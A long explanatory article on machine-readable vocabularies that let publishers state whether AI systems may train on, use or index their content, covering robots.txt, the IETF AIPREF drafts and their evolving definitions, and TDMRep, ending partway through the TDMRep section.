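# Machine-readable preference vocabularies: telling AI systems what they may do with content

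## What a preference vocabulary is, and why robots.txt was not enough

A preference vocabulary is a fixed list of named uses of online content, such as AI training or search, each of which a publisher can mark as allowed or disallowed in a form that software can read. The publisher puts the marks in a file on the website or sends them with each page, and the companies that collect pages for search engines and AI models are supposed to read them. Several organisations have designed such schemes in the 2020s. The most prominent attempt at a common scheme comes from AI Preferences (AIPREF), a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

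For a long time, most sites had a good reason to let automated programs copy their pages, because search engines did much of the copying and sent back visitors, to whom the sites could show advertisements. Thomson, in *aipref update*, argues that AI has upset this exchange because chatbot answers replace some of those visits, while the companies behind the chatbots send large numbers of requests of their own, which sites pay to serve. Thomson, a Mozilla engineer who co-writes the AIPREF drafts, does not think the change is wholly bad, since a direct answer often serves people better than a page of links. Publishers have been more critical, and Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, recalls years of disputes between them and the companies that crawl the web, in courts, standards bodies and public forums. By Thomson's account, site owners most often ask to stay in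 search results while keeping their pages out of model training and other automated processing. The tool they already had, a file called robots.txt, offers no direct way to ask for that.

### How robots.txt works

A crawler is a program that requests web pages automatically, follows the links in them and requests the pages it finds there. In 1994 Martijn Koster defined a convention by which a site could ask crawlers to stay away from some of its pages. The site places a plain text file named robots.txt at the top level of its address, and a crawler consults the file before it fetches anything else. The convention had no formal standard until September 2022, when Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, set it out as RFC 9309. A short file might look like this:

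```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /shop/
```

The file consists of groups. Each group starts with one or more User-agent lines, which name crawlers, followed by the rules for those crawlers. A crawler looks for groups under its own name and merges the rules if it finds several. If it finds none, it uses the group with the asterisk. It then compares the address of the page it wants with the path in each rule, and the rule with the longest matching path applies. Most crawlers may therefore fetch everything in the folder /archive/free/, such as /archive/free/essay.html, but nothing else in /archive/, because the Allow path "/archive/free/" is longer than the Disallow path "/archive/". If an Allow and a Disallow rule tie, the Allow rule applies. Crawlers may also fetch any page that matches no rule.

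ExampleBot has its own group, so the asterisk group does not apply to it and it may fetch the whole archive. A site owner who adds a group for one crawler but forgets to repeat the general rules in it unintentionally loosens the restrictions on that crawler.

Koster and colleagues also specify that a crawler may fetch anything on the site if the server responds that the robots.txt file does not exist, but must treat the entire site as closed if the server is failing. A crawler should not rely on a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours, so a change can take up to a day to have effect.

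Robots.txt does not block crawlers. Koster and colleagues write that its rules are "not a form of access authorization" and recommend real security measures for pages that need protection, partly because anyone can read the paths listed in the file. A site that wants to stop a crawler has to refuse its requests, which it can recognise by the crawler's network address or the name the crawler sends. Thomson calls robots.txt a polite request and believes that most crawlers respect it, because an AI company that ignored it would damage its reputation and annoy its competitors, whom sites might block next. This is an informed engineer's judgement, and he offers no measurements to support it.

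### Fetching a page and using it

Every rule in a robots.txt file concerns only fetching. Suppose a search company is allowed to fetch the free essay in the example, and does. The company can then index the essay, recording what the page contains so that a search engine can list it with a link when somebody searches for the subject. It can also train a model on the essay, using the text to change the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. The effect stays in the model even after the company deletes its copy of the page.

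In grounding, the system finds the essay when a user asks a question and gives the text to the model as input for its answer. The model's parameters do not change. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) describes how Google does this in its Gemini products, using content from the search index.

The essay's author might welcome indexing, refuse training and be undecided about grounding. The Allow and Disallow rules in robots.txt cannot express these preferences. If the author disallows the essay's path, compliant crawlers will not fetch it for any of the three uses. If the author allows it, the file does not specify how the essay may be used once fetched.

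The AIPREF drafts separate fetching content from using it. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) keeps the Allow and Disallow lines for fetching and adds a Content-Usage line for preferences about use. In its example, a site blocks crawlers from the folder /never/, allows training on pages in /ai-ok/, and states a preference against training on everything else. A crawler may fetch both /test and /ai-ok/test, but the site prefers that nobody train on /test. The page /never/test has no usage preference, because the draft attaches preferences only to pages that a crawler may fetch. A company that obtained that page another way would find nothing in the file about how to use it.

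Preferences about how content is used are harder to check than preferences about fetching it. A fetch leaves a trace in the server's logs, so a site can catch a crawler that requests a page after the owner has asked it not to. Training happens inside a company, where the site owner can't see it. Thomson concedes that site owners "have no obvious way of checking" whether anyone respects a preference about use, and he describes such a preference as an act of trust in the company that receives it.

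### One name for each purpose

Site owners and AI companies have meanwhile made do with names. OpenAI runs one crawler, GPTBot, for training and another, OAI-SearchBot, for search in ChatGPT. A site that wants the second without the first can use a file of the kind that appears in AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese guide for site owners:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

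User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

This comes close to "search yes, training no", though the file contains neither word. Readers have to learn each crawler's purpose from OpenAI's documentation, and the arrangement works only as long as OpenAI keeps the pages each crawler collects separate.

Google went a step further with Google-Extended, a name that sites can use in robots.txt although it belongs to no separate crawler. Google's ordinary crawler collects pages for search, and a site's rules for Google-Extended control whether Google may also use those pages to train future Gemini models and to ground answers in Gemini Apps and in Vertex AI, its platform for developers. According to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt out toggle*, the choice affects neither a site's inclusion in Google Search nor its ranking there. Google-Extended is thus already a statement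 about use, written where robots.txt normally names a crawler. Such a name for a purpose is called a policy token. This one covers both training and grounding, and Sasson found no way in Google's crawler documentation to refuse training but allow grounding.

Robots.txt rules identify crawlers by name, and the list of names keeps growing. WrittenlyHub's *Anthropic Now Has Three Separate Crawlers. Your Robots.txt Needs a Rethink* explains that Anthropic now lists ClaudeBot, Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot, and that blocking each one has different consequences for a site. A site that wants to refuse training at just three companies needs rules for GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Google-Extended, and to refuse it elsewhere, it has to find out the names of the other companies' crawlers. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* also describes how site operators had to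 identify individual crawlers and keep separate rules for every provider.

A crawler that the owner has never heard of falls into the asterisk group. Thomson points out that a strict default can shut out new services the owner would have welcomed, while a lenient one can seem to endorse uses the owner never considered. Nobody can choose that default well, because owners have views about known uses and the default makes them decide about unknown programs. A company that collects pages for several purposes also has to crawl the same site several times, under a different name each time, if it wants owners to be able to tell the purposes apart.

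A shared vocabulary is based on the expectation that new uses of content will appear more slowly than new crawlers. If there is one agreed way to write "no training", a new crawler can read it on its first visit, and a company can fetch a page once and sort it by permitted use afterwards. Owners lose nuance, since they can express only the preferences that the vocabulary has terms for. Thomson considers the short list of terms an advantage, because people can understand it and programmers can implement it.

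### The parts of a usable permission

Suppose a magazine allows its essays to appear in search results but doesn't allow anyone to train a model on them without paying. A person can understand this policy immediately, but a program needs more detail. It needs a definition of training precise enough to decide whether, say, tuning a search engine's ranking model counts. It needs to know which files the policy covers, and whether they include a copy of an essay on another site. The magazine hasn't mentioned grounding, so the program needs a rule for uses the policy doesn't mention, and another for cases where the author's own website contradicts the magazine's. Somebody has to state the price and record the payment. The magazine may also be unable to set terms for the photographs beside an essay, because it may have licensed them from an agency that holds the rights. And the company that runs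 the program will want to know what happens if it ignores the policy.

Robots.txt is limited as a preference vocabulary. It applies only to paths on one server, can distinguish uses only by naming crawlers, allows whatever it does not forbid, and cannot attach conditions. Only someone who can edit the file can state preferences in it, so a photographer whose pictures appear on a newspaper's site has no way to do so there.

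In *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, Keller and Thomson (2026) call the digital file or stream that a preference covers an asset, and whoever expresses the preference the declaring party. A statement of preference can allow or disallow any of three categories of use, roughly training a generative model, giving the asset to such a model as input, and search. The recipient assigns each category one of three values, "allowed", "disallowed" or "unknown". In the format they propose, "train-ai=n" is a complete statement that disallows training and leaves the other two uses unknown. The "unknown" value is a departure from robots.txt, where a page without a matching rule is open. Keller and Thomson deliberately attach no conditions to a preference and leave open whether a recipient has to follow it.

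### The main schemes and their standing

Other designers have made different choices. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) grew out of an opt-out from text and data mining in EU copyright law. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, promotes Content Signals. The Internet-Draft *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025) put them before the IETF. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) adds licence terms, including payment. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the well-known copyright licences, designed CC signals to ask AI developers to give something back for what they use. The newest scheme, which Kelley proposed in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* on 30 October 2026, is a policy token for training that several companies would share.

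| Scheme | Date | Author | Where the signal sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | 1994; RFC 9309 in 2022 | Martijn Koster; later the IETF | Text file at the top level of the site |
| TDMRep | 2024 (final report) | Community group at the W3C, a web standards body | File at a fixed address on the site, HTTP header or page metadata |
| AIPREF | Drafts since 2025 | IETF working group | Content-Usage line in robots.txt, or HTTP header |
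| Content Signals | 2025 | Cloudflare | Line in robots.txt |
| RSL | 2025 | RSL Collective | Licence file, with a link from robots.txt and other places |
| CC signals | 2025 (proposal) | Creative Commons | robots.txt or HTTP header, as an addition to AIPREF's format |
| Shared training token | October 2026 | Kevin Kelley, Anthropic | User-agent line in robots.txt |

An HTTP header (last column) is a line of information that a server sends with a page but a browser does not display.

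These schemes differ greatly in standing, and the IETF's terms for its documents are easy to misread. Each IETF working group has a charter that defines its task, and its documents begin as Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit. The page for Kelley's proposal carries the IETF's standard warning that such an individual draft has "no formal standing" in the standards process. A working group can adopt an individual draft, after which the group, rather than the author alone, decides what goes into it. AIPREF, for example, issued a call for adoption on an earlier text, *Indicating Preferences Regarding Content Usage*, and then replaced it with its own attachment draft.

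A working group can adopt a draft without agreeing on its contents. An Internet-Draft expires after at most six months unless its authors renew it, and the September 2026 version of Keller and Thomson's vocabulary opens with a notice that its contents do not reflect the working group's consensus. An RFC like RFC 9309 requires public review and approval by the Internet Engineering Steering Group, and represents the consensus of the IETF community. Of the seven schemes in the table, only robots.txt has reached that stage. Companies can support a scheme before it becomes an RFC. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on the day Kelley submitted his draft that they would honour the token, and Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Anthropic has begun to build support for it.

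AIPREF's charter, reproduced on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts* page, calls for a standard vocabulary for preferences about AI, standard ways to attach those preferences to content, and a standard method for reconciling multiple preferences. It excludes work on technical enforcement, crawler authentication, preference registries, and auditing AI training.

The IETF approved the charter for its AI Preferences working group on 7 January 2025 and expected finished specifications by the end of that August. In September, the group asked its members for final comments, and several raised objections so basic that it had to reconsider its approach. Both deadlines moved to August 2026 that month, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* history page, and the group has since missed that date too. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025)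 explains that one of the main objections was to the list of uses, on the grounds that AI is a technique and a publisher's preference ought to be about a purpose.

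## Naming the uses: training, use as input, and search

A category of use has to mean the same thing to parties who have never spoken to each other. If a magazine and a company that reads its "train-ai=n" understand training differently, the company can follow the statement in good faith and still do what the magazine meant to refuse.

Version 08 of the AIPREF vocabulary appeared on the IETF's mailing list on 14 September 2026 and was still the latest at the end of November.

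### The definitions of September 2026

In version 08, Keller and Thomson define three categories:

| Category | Label | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Training | train-ai | "Using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model" | Training models that people use only for non-generative tasks |
| AI Use | ai-use | "Using an asset as input to a generative AI model", if the asset "is not directly provided by the user" | Anything that counts as AI Training |
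| Search | search | Using an asset in an application whose primary purpose is "to select assets and direct users to the location of those assets" | Using assets to generate summaries |

The definitions of AI Training and AI Use both depend on the term "generative AI model", which means a model that somebody uses, or makes available for use, to generate synthetic content such as text or images. A model for classification, ranking or scoring does not count, even if it outputs reasons for its scores.

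A use counts as Search only if every result shown links to the place where the company retrieved the asset and any excerpts help the user judge whether the result is relevant. The application may translate titles and excerpts or read them aloud. A site that allows Search also allows any processing within the search application, including training models on the site's pages, provided the company uses those models and their output only for search that meets both conditions.

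The definition ends with a rule of precedence: Search "overrides any usage that falls into other categories", including AI Training and AI Use. The rule protects sites that refuse training but want to appear in search results, because search engines train models on the pages they index. Our magazine can now write:

```
train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y
```

A search company that follows this statement can index the essays, train its ranking model on them and show a link with two lines of text. It will not train a chatbot on them or give them to a chatbot to use in an answer.

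Keller and Thomson write that their categories describe "concrete, observable outcomes" and are meant to avoid the internal details of systems. Search largely fits that description because anyone can look at a page of results, but AI Training does not, because outsiders cannot observe training. The earlier versions help explain this inconsistency.

### How the list of uses changed

| Version | Date | Categories |
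|---|---|---|
| 01 | June 2025 | Text and Data Mining, containing AI Training, Generative AI Training, AI Inference and Search |
| 02 | July 2025 | Automated Processing, containing AI Training, Generative AI Training, AI Use and Search |
| 03 | September 2025 | Automated Processing, containing AI Training, Generative AI Training and Search |
| 05 | December 2025 | Foundation Model Production; Search |
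| 06 | April 2026 | AI Model Training; Search |
| 07 | August 2026 | AI Model Training, with a narrower definition; Search |
| 08 | September 2026 | AI Training; AI Use; Search |

In the June 2025 version, Keller and Thomson nested the categories inside one another. The outermost was text and data mining, a term from EU copyright law for the automated analysis of text and data. A preference about a large category also applied to the smaller ones inside it, unless the owner had stated a different preference for them. An owner could therefore refuse everything at once and then allow a few exceptions. For example, "tdm=n, ai=y" refuses text and data mining but allows AI training. It includes no preference about training generative models, but that category is inside AI training, so that use is allowed too. Giving the asset to a trained model as input, which the draft called AI inference, is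 directly inside text and data mining, so it is refused.

Participants at a two-day meeting in London in July 2025 disagreed about whether to have a category for inference, covering every use of an asset by a trained AI system. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) sets out both sides, though Open Future is hardly neutral, since Keller is its director of policy. Opponents thought the category was too broad and could interfere with what people may do under copyright exceptions or accessibility law, especially if legislators later made preferences binding. Supporters replied that publishers wanted to control these uses and expected to build businesses on them, and that some existing metadata standards already had such a category.

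The editors kept the category and renamed it AI Use. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) defined it as giving assets to any trained model as input during operation. On 8 August the group's chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, wrote that they saw no path to consensus and told the editors to remove the category. Open Future thought the removal made sense for the time being, but warned that it suited AI developers. Many rightsholders cared more about inference than about training, where they felt that "the damage has already been done".

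On 4 September Nottingham sent out the four remaining categories for final comments (the "last call"), and participants objected to all of them. When the group met in Zürich at the end of the month, participants from AI developers that also run search engines proposed a different way of dividing up uses. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* describes the proposal, which would define categories by what an AI system outputs and how it displays that output, rather than by the stage at which an asset enters the system.

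A small group drafted a category called AI Output, for using an asset to generate what an AI-based system presents to its clients. The group defined search as a subcategory of AI Output in which the output must refer to the source and include nothing from the asset except verbatim excerpts. A search provider then explained that permission to appear in search results would be of little use without permission to train, because search engines need to train on the pages in their index to find good results. The drafters therefore made each output category include the training it requires. They kept a separate category for training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, but did not define it. Participants used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder for "search" because they could not agree on that word, which some thought had too many meanings.

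AI Output lasted about a month. Slides on the IETF's website for a November meeting list the difficulties. It was unclear whether "output" meant something a person sees or anything that leaves the system, and whether a site that refused AI Output still allowed internal uses. If it did, it was also unclear how a company could make sure that the asset had no effect on the output. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated record that carries a warning about its accuracy, describes the group as "back to square one". The chairs expected to remove AI Output and Automated Processing, and Keller and Thomson's December draft contained only Foundation Model Production and Search.

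Publishers now had no term for the uses that worried many of them most. A commentator for EDRLab, which follows the work from the publishing side, wonders why the group spends so much time on search and leaves aside the more important question of AI input. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) records that two participants at the Toronto meeting pressed for such a term. They feared that sites would lose visitors, and that sites' reputations would suffer when their material turned up garbled in answers, for instance in "Frankenstein recipes". Another participant doubted that publishers should control how people use information after publication at all, because she thought this conflicted with the basic bargain of the open web.

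AI Use returned in September 2026 with a narrower definition. The July 2025 definition covered input to any trained model, including a spam filter. The new one covers only input to generative models and excludes anything the user provides directly.

The label "train-ai" stayed the same through all these changes from July 2025 on, but its meaning changed. In Keller and Thomson's version 03, it meant training any machine learning model. In version 05 it meant training or fine-tuning a foundation model; in version 06, producing or refining any model that can generate content; and in version 07, modifying a model that people actually use to generate content. The format has no version number, so if a site published "train-ai=n" in September 2025, its refusal would have come to cover less even though no one had edited the file.

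### Technique or purpose

Eric Rescorla, a veteran internet security engineer, sent a long objection to version 03 during the last call. Nottingham (2025), in *Re: WG Last Call*, reproduced it and split it into eight issues for the group to work through. Rescorla's main complaint was that the categories depended on how current AI systems work.

Rescorla asked the group to imagine a company that collects the same pages as today's AI developers but trains its model on only a few of them and stores the rest. When a user asks a question, the system looks up the relevant stored pages and writes an answer from them. Nothing has changed for the site, because the company still uses its pages to generate new content. Under version 03, however, the company has not trained on the stored pages, since they never affected the model's parameters. Rescorla did not know whether anyone would build such a system,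 but he thought whether a company complies with a preference should not depend on which design turns out to work.

Rescorla proposed sorting uses by what the company produces. The uses range from indexing, which finds the content a user wants and directs the user to it, to substitution, which generates something people can use in place of the source. Summaries with links fall in between, as does original content that competes with no particular source, such as computer code. Rescorla admitted that these uses would be harder to define precisely, but he preferred a definition that roughly fits what site owners dislike to a precise definition of something else.

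Other participants had made similar proposals. According to IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025), the minutes of a June meeting, Timid Robot Zehta of Creative Commons wanted categories to describe the "what" of a use rather than the "how". Ted Hardie suggested starting from people's reasons for stating a preference, according to the IETF summary for November. By April 2026, the chairs said the group had moved to categories based on purpose.

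Defining uses by purpose also has a weakness, because a purpose can change after training ends. Zehta and others in Toronto worried about a "bait-and-switch", in which a company trains a model for some non-generative purpose and later uses it to generate content. A test based on technique avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the company intended. At the March meeting recorded in IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026), one participant had proposed such a test, based on whether a model's weights (its parameters) are changing.

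Open Future had defended the distinction between training and use in August 2025, writing that even a search engine that relies heavily on AI can index and retrieve pages without training on them. As long as that was possible, it argued, owners should be able to allow search and refuse training. The search provider's account in Zürich weakens this argument. If good search results do depend on training, an owner who allows search but refuses all training is asking for something that search companies do not offer.

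Substitution is just as difficult. A one-line answer can replace a page that gives tomorrow's weather forecast but not a novel, so a program would need to know what readers wanted from a page to tell whether an answer replaces it. Hardie and another participant, Victoria Noble, argued in November that weighing such harms was a job for legislators, not a technical standards body.

Version 08 combines the two approaches. AI Training and AI Use describe techniques, but only for models used for a certain purpose, and Search describes a purpose with conditions on the display. Participants at the Toronto meeting had agreed to remove references to weights and parameters from the training definition, because such terms would date quickly and invite loopholes. Keller and Thomson left them out of version 06 that April but put "learned parameters" back in version 07 in August.

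Rescorla's imaginary company would now fall under AI Use because it gives stored pages to a generative model as input. The magazine can stop it only by refusing AI Use as well as AI Training, and an owner who has heard only about training may not think to do that. Rescorla's larger worry still applies. A company could use a non-generative program to extract facts from the essays into a database, which a chatbot then reads. The chatbot never receives the essays, and version 08 doesn't make clear whether the company has used them as input.

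### A catch-all category

The group also disagreed about whether an owner should be able to refuse all automated uses with a single term. According to the IETF minutes of the June 2025 meeting, Krishnan said that a catch-all category would let owners opt out of everything and then allow only the uses they understood and endorsed. Keller gave a legal reason for such a category, arguing that without a term roughly equivalent to text and data mining in EU law, copyright holders in the EU could not use the vocabulary and might turn to another.

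The IETF summary for November includes two more arguments. Bradley Silver said that sites often cannot tell who is crawling them or why, which makes it hard to refuse uses one at a time. Someone the summary calls "Ecker", probably Rescorla, wanted site operators to get a predictable result without having to list every conceivable use.

Lila Bailey objected that Automated Processing, as the draft then defined it, would cover screen readers, captioning and text-to-speech. Meredith Jacob pointed out that most disabled people rely on general-purpose commercial tools. If the makers of those tools follow a broad refusal, they will unintentionally exclude helpful uses. Noble opposed a catch-all in principle, because it would inevitably cover good uses that nobody has thought of yet. Both sides expected a catch-all to reach unforeseen uses, but they disagreed about whether most of those uses would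 be bad for owners or good for the public.

Rescorla doubted during the last call that the automated processing category was needed. In *Re: AI Processing*, a message to the list, Rescorla asked how refusing all automated processing of a folder differed from a Disallow line in robots.txt. On its own, such a refusal is almost no different, because even looking for links in a page is automated processing, so a crawler that respects the refusal can do nothing with the page it has fetched. The two differ once the owner adds an exception, as in "refuse everything except search".

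Two compromises failed. Hardie suggested a category for unknown uses that would sit beside the others rather than contain them. Thomson replied that a use unknown to the owner is also unknown to the company reading the statement, so neither could tell what the category covered. Thomson proposed exempting processing on behalf of a single human user, which would have protected accessibility tools. A participant also complained that nobody had discussed "bots" as the label for Automated Processing. Keller explained in another message in the *AI Processing* thread that he and Thomson had chosen it as an editorial matter.

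The catch-all has not returned, so the vocabulary leaves some uses uncovered. A company can train a medical classifier on a site's pages, count words across them or copy prices from them into a table, and none of this falls under AI Training, AI Use or Search. An owner who objects has only the crawling rules of robots.txt. Even so, the narrow list is probably better for a vocabulary that many people will apply without reading the definitions. Open Future had predicted that owners without a term for inference would refuse all automated processing except search. Many would then have refused far more than they objected to. With AI Use in the vocabulary, they can refuse chatbot answers without also refusing spam filters and research.

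### Hard cases under version 08

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. It changes the model's parameters, so a company that fine-tunes a chatbot on the magazine's essays is doing AI Training. It is less clear whether low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources, also counts, because the engineer freezes the original parameters and trains a small adapter alongside them. The original model multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the adapted model multiplies it by W + BA, where B and A are two much thinner matrices that make up the adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 65,000 at a typical small size (rank 8).

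B and A are better read as learned parameters too, since the adapted model cannot produce its output without them. A company could still argue that it has not modified the model's learned parameters, because W is unchanged. The participants in Toronto evidently wanted B and A to count. They discussed an explanatory note that would have covered any use that changes or refines a model, with LoRA among its examples, but version 08 contains no such note. If the company only puts an essay into the model's prompt, that falls under AI Use.

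Suppose next that a company trains a language model that can write essays on the magazine's pages, but only to rank news articles by quality. This is not AI Training, because Keller and Thomson exclude models that perform only non-generative tasks, even if those models can generate content. Giving the ranking model an essay to score is not AI Use either. Under version 06, the magazine's refusal would have covered the training, because the model can generate content.

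The definition of AI Training includes the word "exclusively", but the definition of a generative AI model does not. It leaves out models that people use for classification, ranking or scoring. Read literally, that would exempt most chatbots, since customers often use them to classify text. The editors can hardly have meant this. A harder question is when a company has to judge what a model is for, which Version 08 does not specify. If the company puts its ranking model into a chatbot a year later, people will use the model to generate content, but the training on the magazine's pages will be long over. A draft provision would require companies that distribute a model to pass on the preferences attached to its training material, but the group has not decided whether to keep it. Training that relies on permission for Search is a clearer case, because the company may use the resulting model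 only for search.

An AI summary above a list of links falls outside Search, because the definition excludes summaries. If the search engine gives the magazine's essay to a generative model to write that summary, that is AI Use. With "ai-use=n, search=y", the search engine should still link to the essay but should not use it to generate the summary.

The boundary blurs when a product mixes the two. In version 03, Keller and Thomson counted only the parts of an application that direct users to content as Search. Version 08 uses the application's primary purpose as the test but does not define how much of a product is one application. A company could treat its list of links as a search application and the summary above it as something else. It could hardly do the same with a chatbot that adds a few links to each answer, because the chatbot's primary purpose is to answer questions. The boundary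 is also unclear for excerpts. Toronto participants voted by 75% to 25% to drop the requirement that excerpts be verbatim, mainly to allow translation and text-to-speech. Some then asked how to tell a lightly adapted excerpt from a summary, and the definition's only test is whether an excerpt helps users judge relevance.

A user who uploads an essay to a chatbot has directly provided it, so AI Use does not apply. A note in version 08 of the draft leaves open whether AI Use applies when the user instead pastes the essay's web address and the chatbot fetches the page. Some participants in Toronto feared that people would get around a site's wishes by pasting addresses. But if pasted addresses count as AI Use, "ai-use=n" also covers a blind reader who asks an AI browser to describe a photograph on the page she has open, which is close to the harm that Bailey and Jacob warned about. A request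 such as "find me three reviews of this hotel" seems easier to classify as AI Use, since the system picks the assets itself.

The last case concerns the override. Suppose the magazine writes only "train-ai=n" and does not mention search. A search company wants to train a model on the essays that will translate excerpts in its results and do nothing else. The model generates text, so this is AI Training, but it is also processing inside a search application. If the magazine had written "search=y", the override would allow the training. If it had written "search=n, train-ai=y", the override would presumably rule it out. With search unknown, two readings are possible:

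- The override moves the whole job into the Search category, whatever value Search has. The magazine's preference about the job is then unknown, and its refusal of training does not apply.
- Only a stated preference about Search can override another preference. The magazine has stated none, so "train-ai=n" applies and the company should not train.

The wording of the override favours the first reading, since the category itself overrides other uses, rather than a preference about it. The preceding paragraph favours the second, because it bases the permission to train on "a preference to allow" Search. Version 03 also referred to preferences for Search. The rule for combining several statements does not resolve the question, since it works on one category at a time. Until the editors clarify this, an owner who wants to refuse training but stay in search results should write "search=y" explicitly.

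### Could an outsider notice a breach?

The definitions differ in how much can be checked by an outsider such as a magazine, which has to rely on what it can see. Slides from November 2025 on the IETF's website include the question of what test could show whether a company complies. According to the session summary, Thomson answered that he had in mind a test for the company itself, which knows what its system does.

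Search is the easiest category to check. If the magazine has refused Search, an editor can look up an essay's title and see whether the essay appears in the results. If the magazine has allowed it, anyone can see whether the result links to the essay and shows an excerpt rather than a summary. But an editor cannot see whether a search engine used the essay to rank other pages without showing it, or whether the company later moved a model trained for search into another product.

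The magazine can sometimes detect AI Use. It could publish a page containing an invented name, wait until a chatbot company's crawler has fetched the page, and then ask the chatbot about the name. A correct answer within the hour, with a link to the page, would be good evidence that the model received the page as input. Without a link the evidence is weaker, because the chatbot might have found the name on another site that had copied it. The magazine also cannot see whether other users provided its pages themselves, which the definition permits. If an AI agent reads a hotel review and only makes a booking, there may be no text to compare with the original.

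AI Training is the hardest use to detect. If a model without web access recites several paragraphs of an essay, its training data very probably included a copy of the essay. The magazine still has to show that the company got that copy from a source carrying the refusal, and that the training took place after the refusal appeared. A model that recites nothing may still have been trained on the essay. Under version 08 the magazine also needs to know what people use the model for, which a company does not have to disclose if it keeps the model for internal work.

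## What a statement covers: paths, files, works and time

A refusal of AI training can be clear about the use but not about which copies it covers. Suppose the magazine publishes an essay about tides with a photograph of a harbour. A fan reposts the essay on a blog, a news site buys the photograph and shows a smaller version of it, and a student quotes two paragraphs in a thesis. The editors would call these the same essay and the same photograph, but a program finds different files at different addresses and needs a rule to tell whether the magazine's refusal covers them.

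A scheme can tie a statement to a location, such as a folder on a magazine's server, or write it into the file. It can also tie the statement to the work, whichever file contains it, through a registry that programs search by content. Publishers often cannot choose freely among these options, as three cases from EDRLab show. A newspaper with its own server can set headers and place files there. A blogger on Medium depends on the platform's editing tool to insert metadata in the article's HTML or in its pictures and videos. A book publisher that sells through many shops has to put the signal in the ebook or its trade data.

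### The AIPREF header and robots.txt line

Version 05 of the AIPREF attachment draft, from August 2026, defines two methods. Both work at the moment a server delivers an asset. In the first, the server sends the statement as a header with the asset:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: text/plain
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

Illyes and Thomson specify that the header covers "the content of a message, not the resource". On the web, a resource is whatever an address refers to, and its content can change. If the company's crawler fetches the magazine's front page with this header on Monday and without it on Tuesday, the refusal covers only Monday's version.

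A program can also send the header with a file it uploads. A photographer uploading a picture to a newspaper's server could attach a refusal, and the server could repeat it whenever it delivers the picture. Illyes and Thomson point out that servers would need new software to do this, and that passing the preference on would still be optional.

The second method is the Content-Usage line in robots.txt. In a forerunner of the draft, Thomson (2025), in *Short Usage Preference Strings for Automated Processing*, had proposed a line that applied to a whole group, so a site could not tell the same crawler to treat two folders differently. The current line has an optional path. The draft's example file contains these rules, shown here in a different order within each group, which does not change their meaning:

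```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /never/
Content-Usage: /ai-ok/ train-ai=y
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Allow: /

User-Agent: ExampleBot
Content-Usage: train-ai=y
Allow: /
```

A crawler checks whether it may fetch a page before it looks for a usage preference, and at both stages the rule with the longest matching path applies. The page /ai-ok/test matches both lines in the first group, because a line without a path covers the whole site. The line with the longer path applies, so the stated preference is to allow training.

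| Page | Most crawlers | ExampleBot |
|---|---|---|
| /test | May fetch; training disallowed | May fetch; training allowed |
| /never/test | May not fetch; no usage preference | May fetch; training allowed |
| /ai-ok/test | May fetch; training allowed | May fetch; training allowed |

The owner in this example evidently wants to be generous to ExampleBot, but separate groups can also have effects that owners don't expect. Suppose the magazine added a group for GPTBot in 2024 containing only "Disallow: /drafts/", and in 2026 it adds "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to the asterisk group. GPTBot's operator finds no preference about any of the essays. The new refusal doesn't apply to the crawlers that the owner worried about enough to name, unless the owner repeats the line in every named group.

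Paths can cause a similar mistake. Suppose the magazine writes "Content-Usage: train-ai=n, ai-use=n" for the whole site and "Content-Usage: /ai-ok/ train-ai=y" for one folder, intending an exception only for training. Illyes and Thomson apply the matching rules for Allow and Disallow, under which the longest match replaces the others. Pages in /ai-ok/ would then have no preference about AI Use. The draft has no example of this, and a programmer could assume that the two lines combine, so it would be safer for the magazine to repeat "ai-use=n" in the second line.

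### TDMRep's file, headers and tags

TDMRep lets rightsholders express fewer things, but in more places. W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)* (2024), the final report of the community group that designed the protocol, defines two properties. The first, tdm-reservation, is 1 if the rightsholder reserves the right to mine the content and 0 if anyone may mine it without asking. The second, tdm-policy, is optional and gives the address of a policy, either a page for people or a file in the rights language ODRL, where a company can find out whom to contact and what licences it might get.

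A value of 1 reserves text and data mining as a whole, so owners cannot use it to treat search and training differently. According to W3C's *Notes, April 15th, 2025* (2025), the group's own members discussed the risk that an opt-out from mining would interfere with search and discovery.

A site can state its choice for many pages at once in a file called tdmrep.json, which it keeps in a folder named .well-known. The magazine could reserve everything except a folder of free pictures:

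```
[
  { "location": "/pictures/free/*.jpg", "tdm-reservation": 0 },
  { "location": "/", "tdm-reservation": 1 }
]
```

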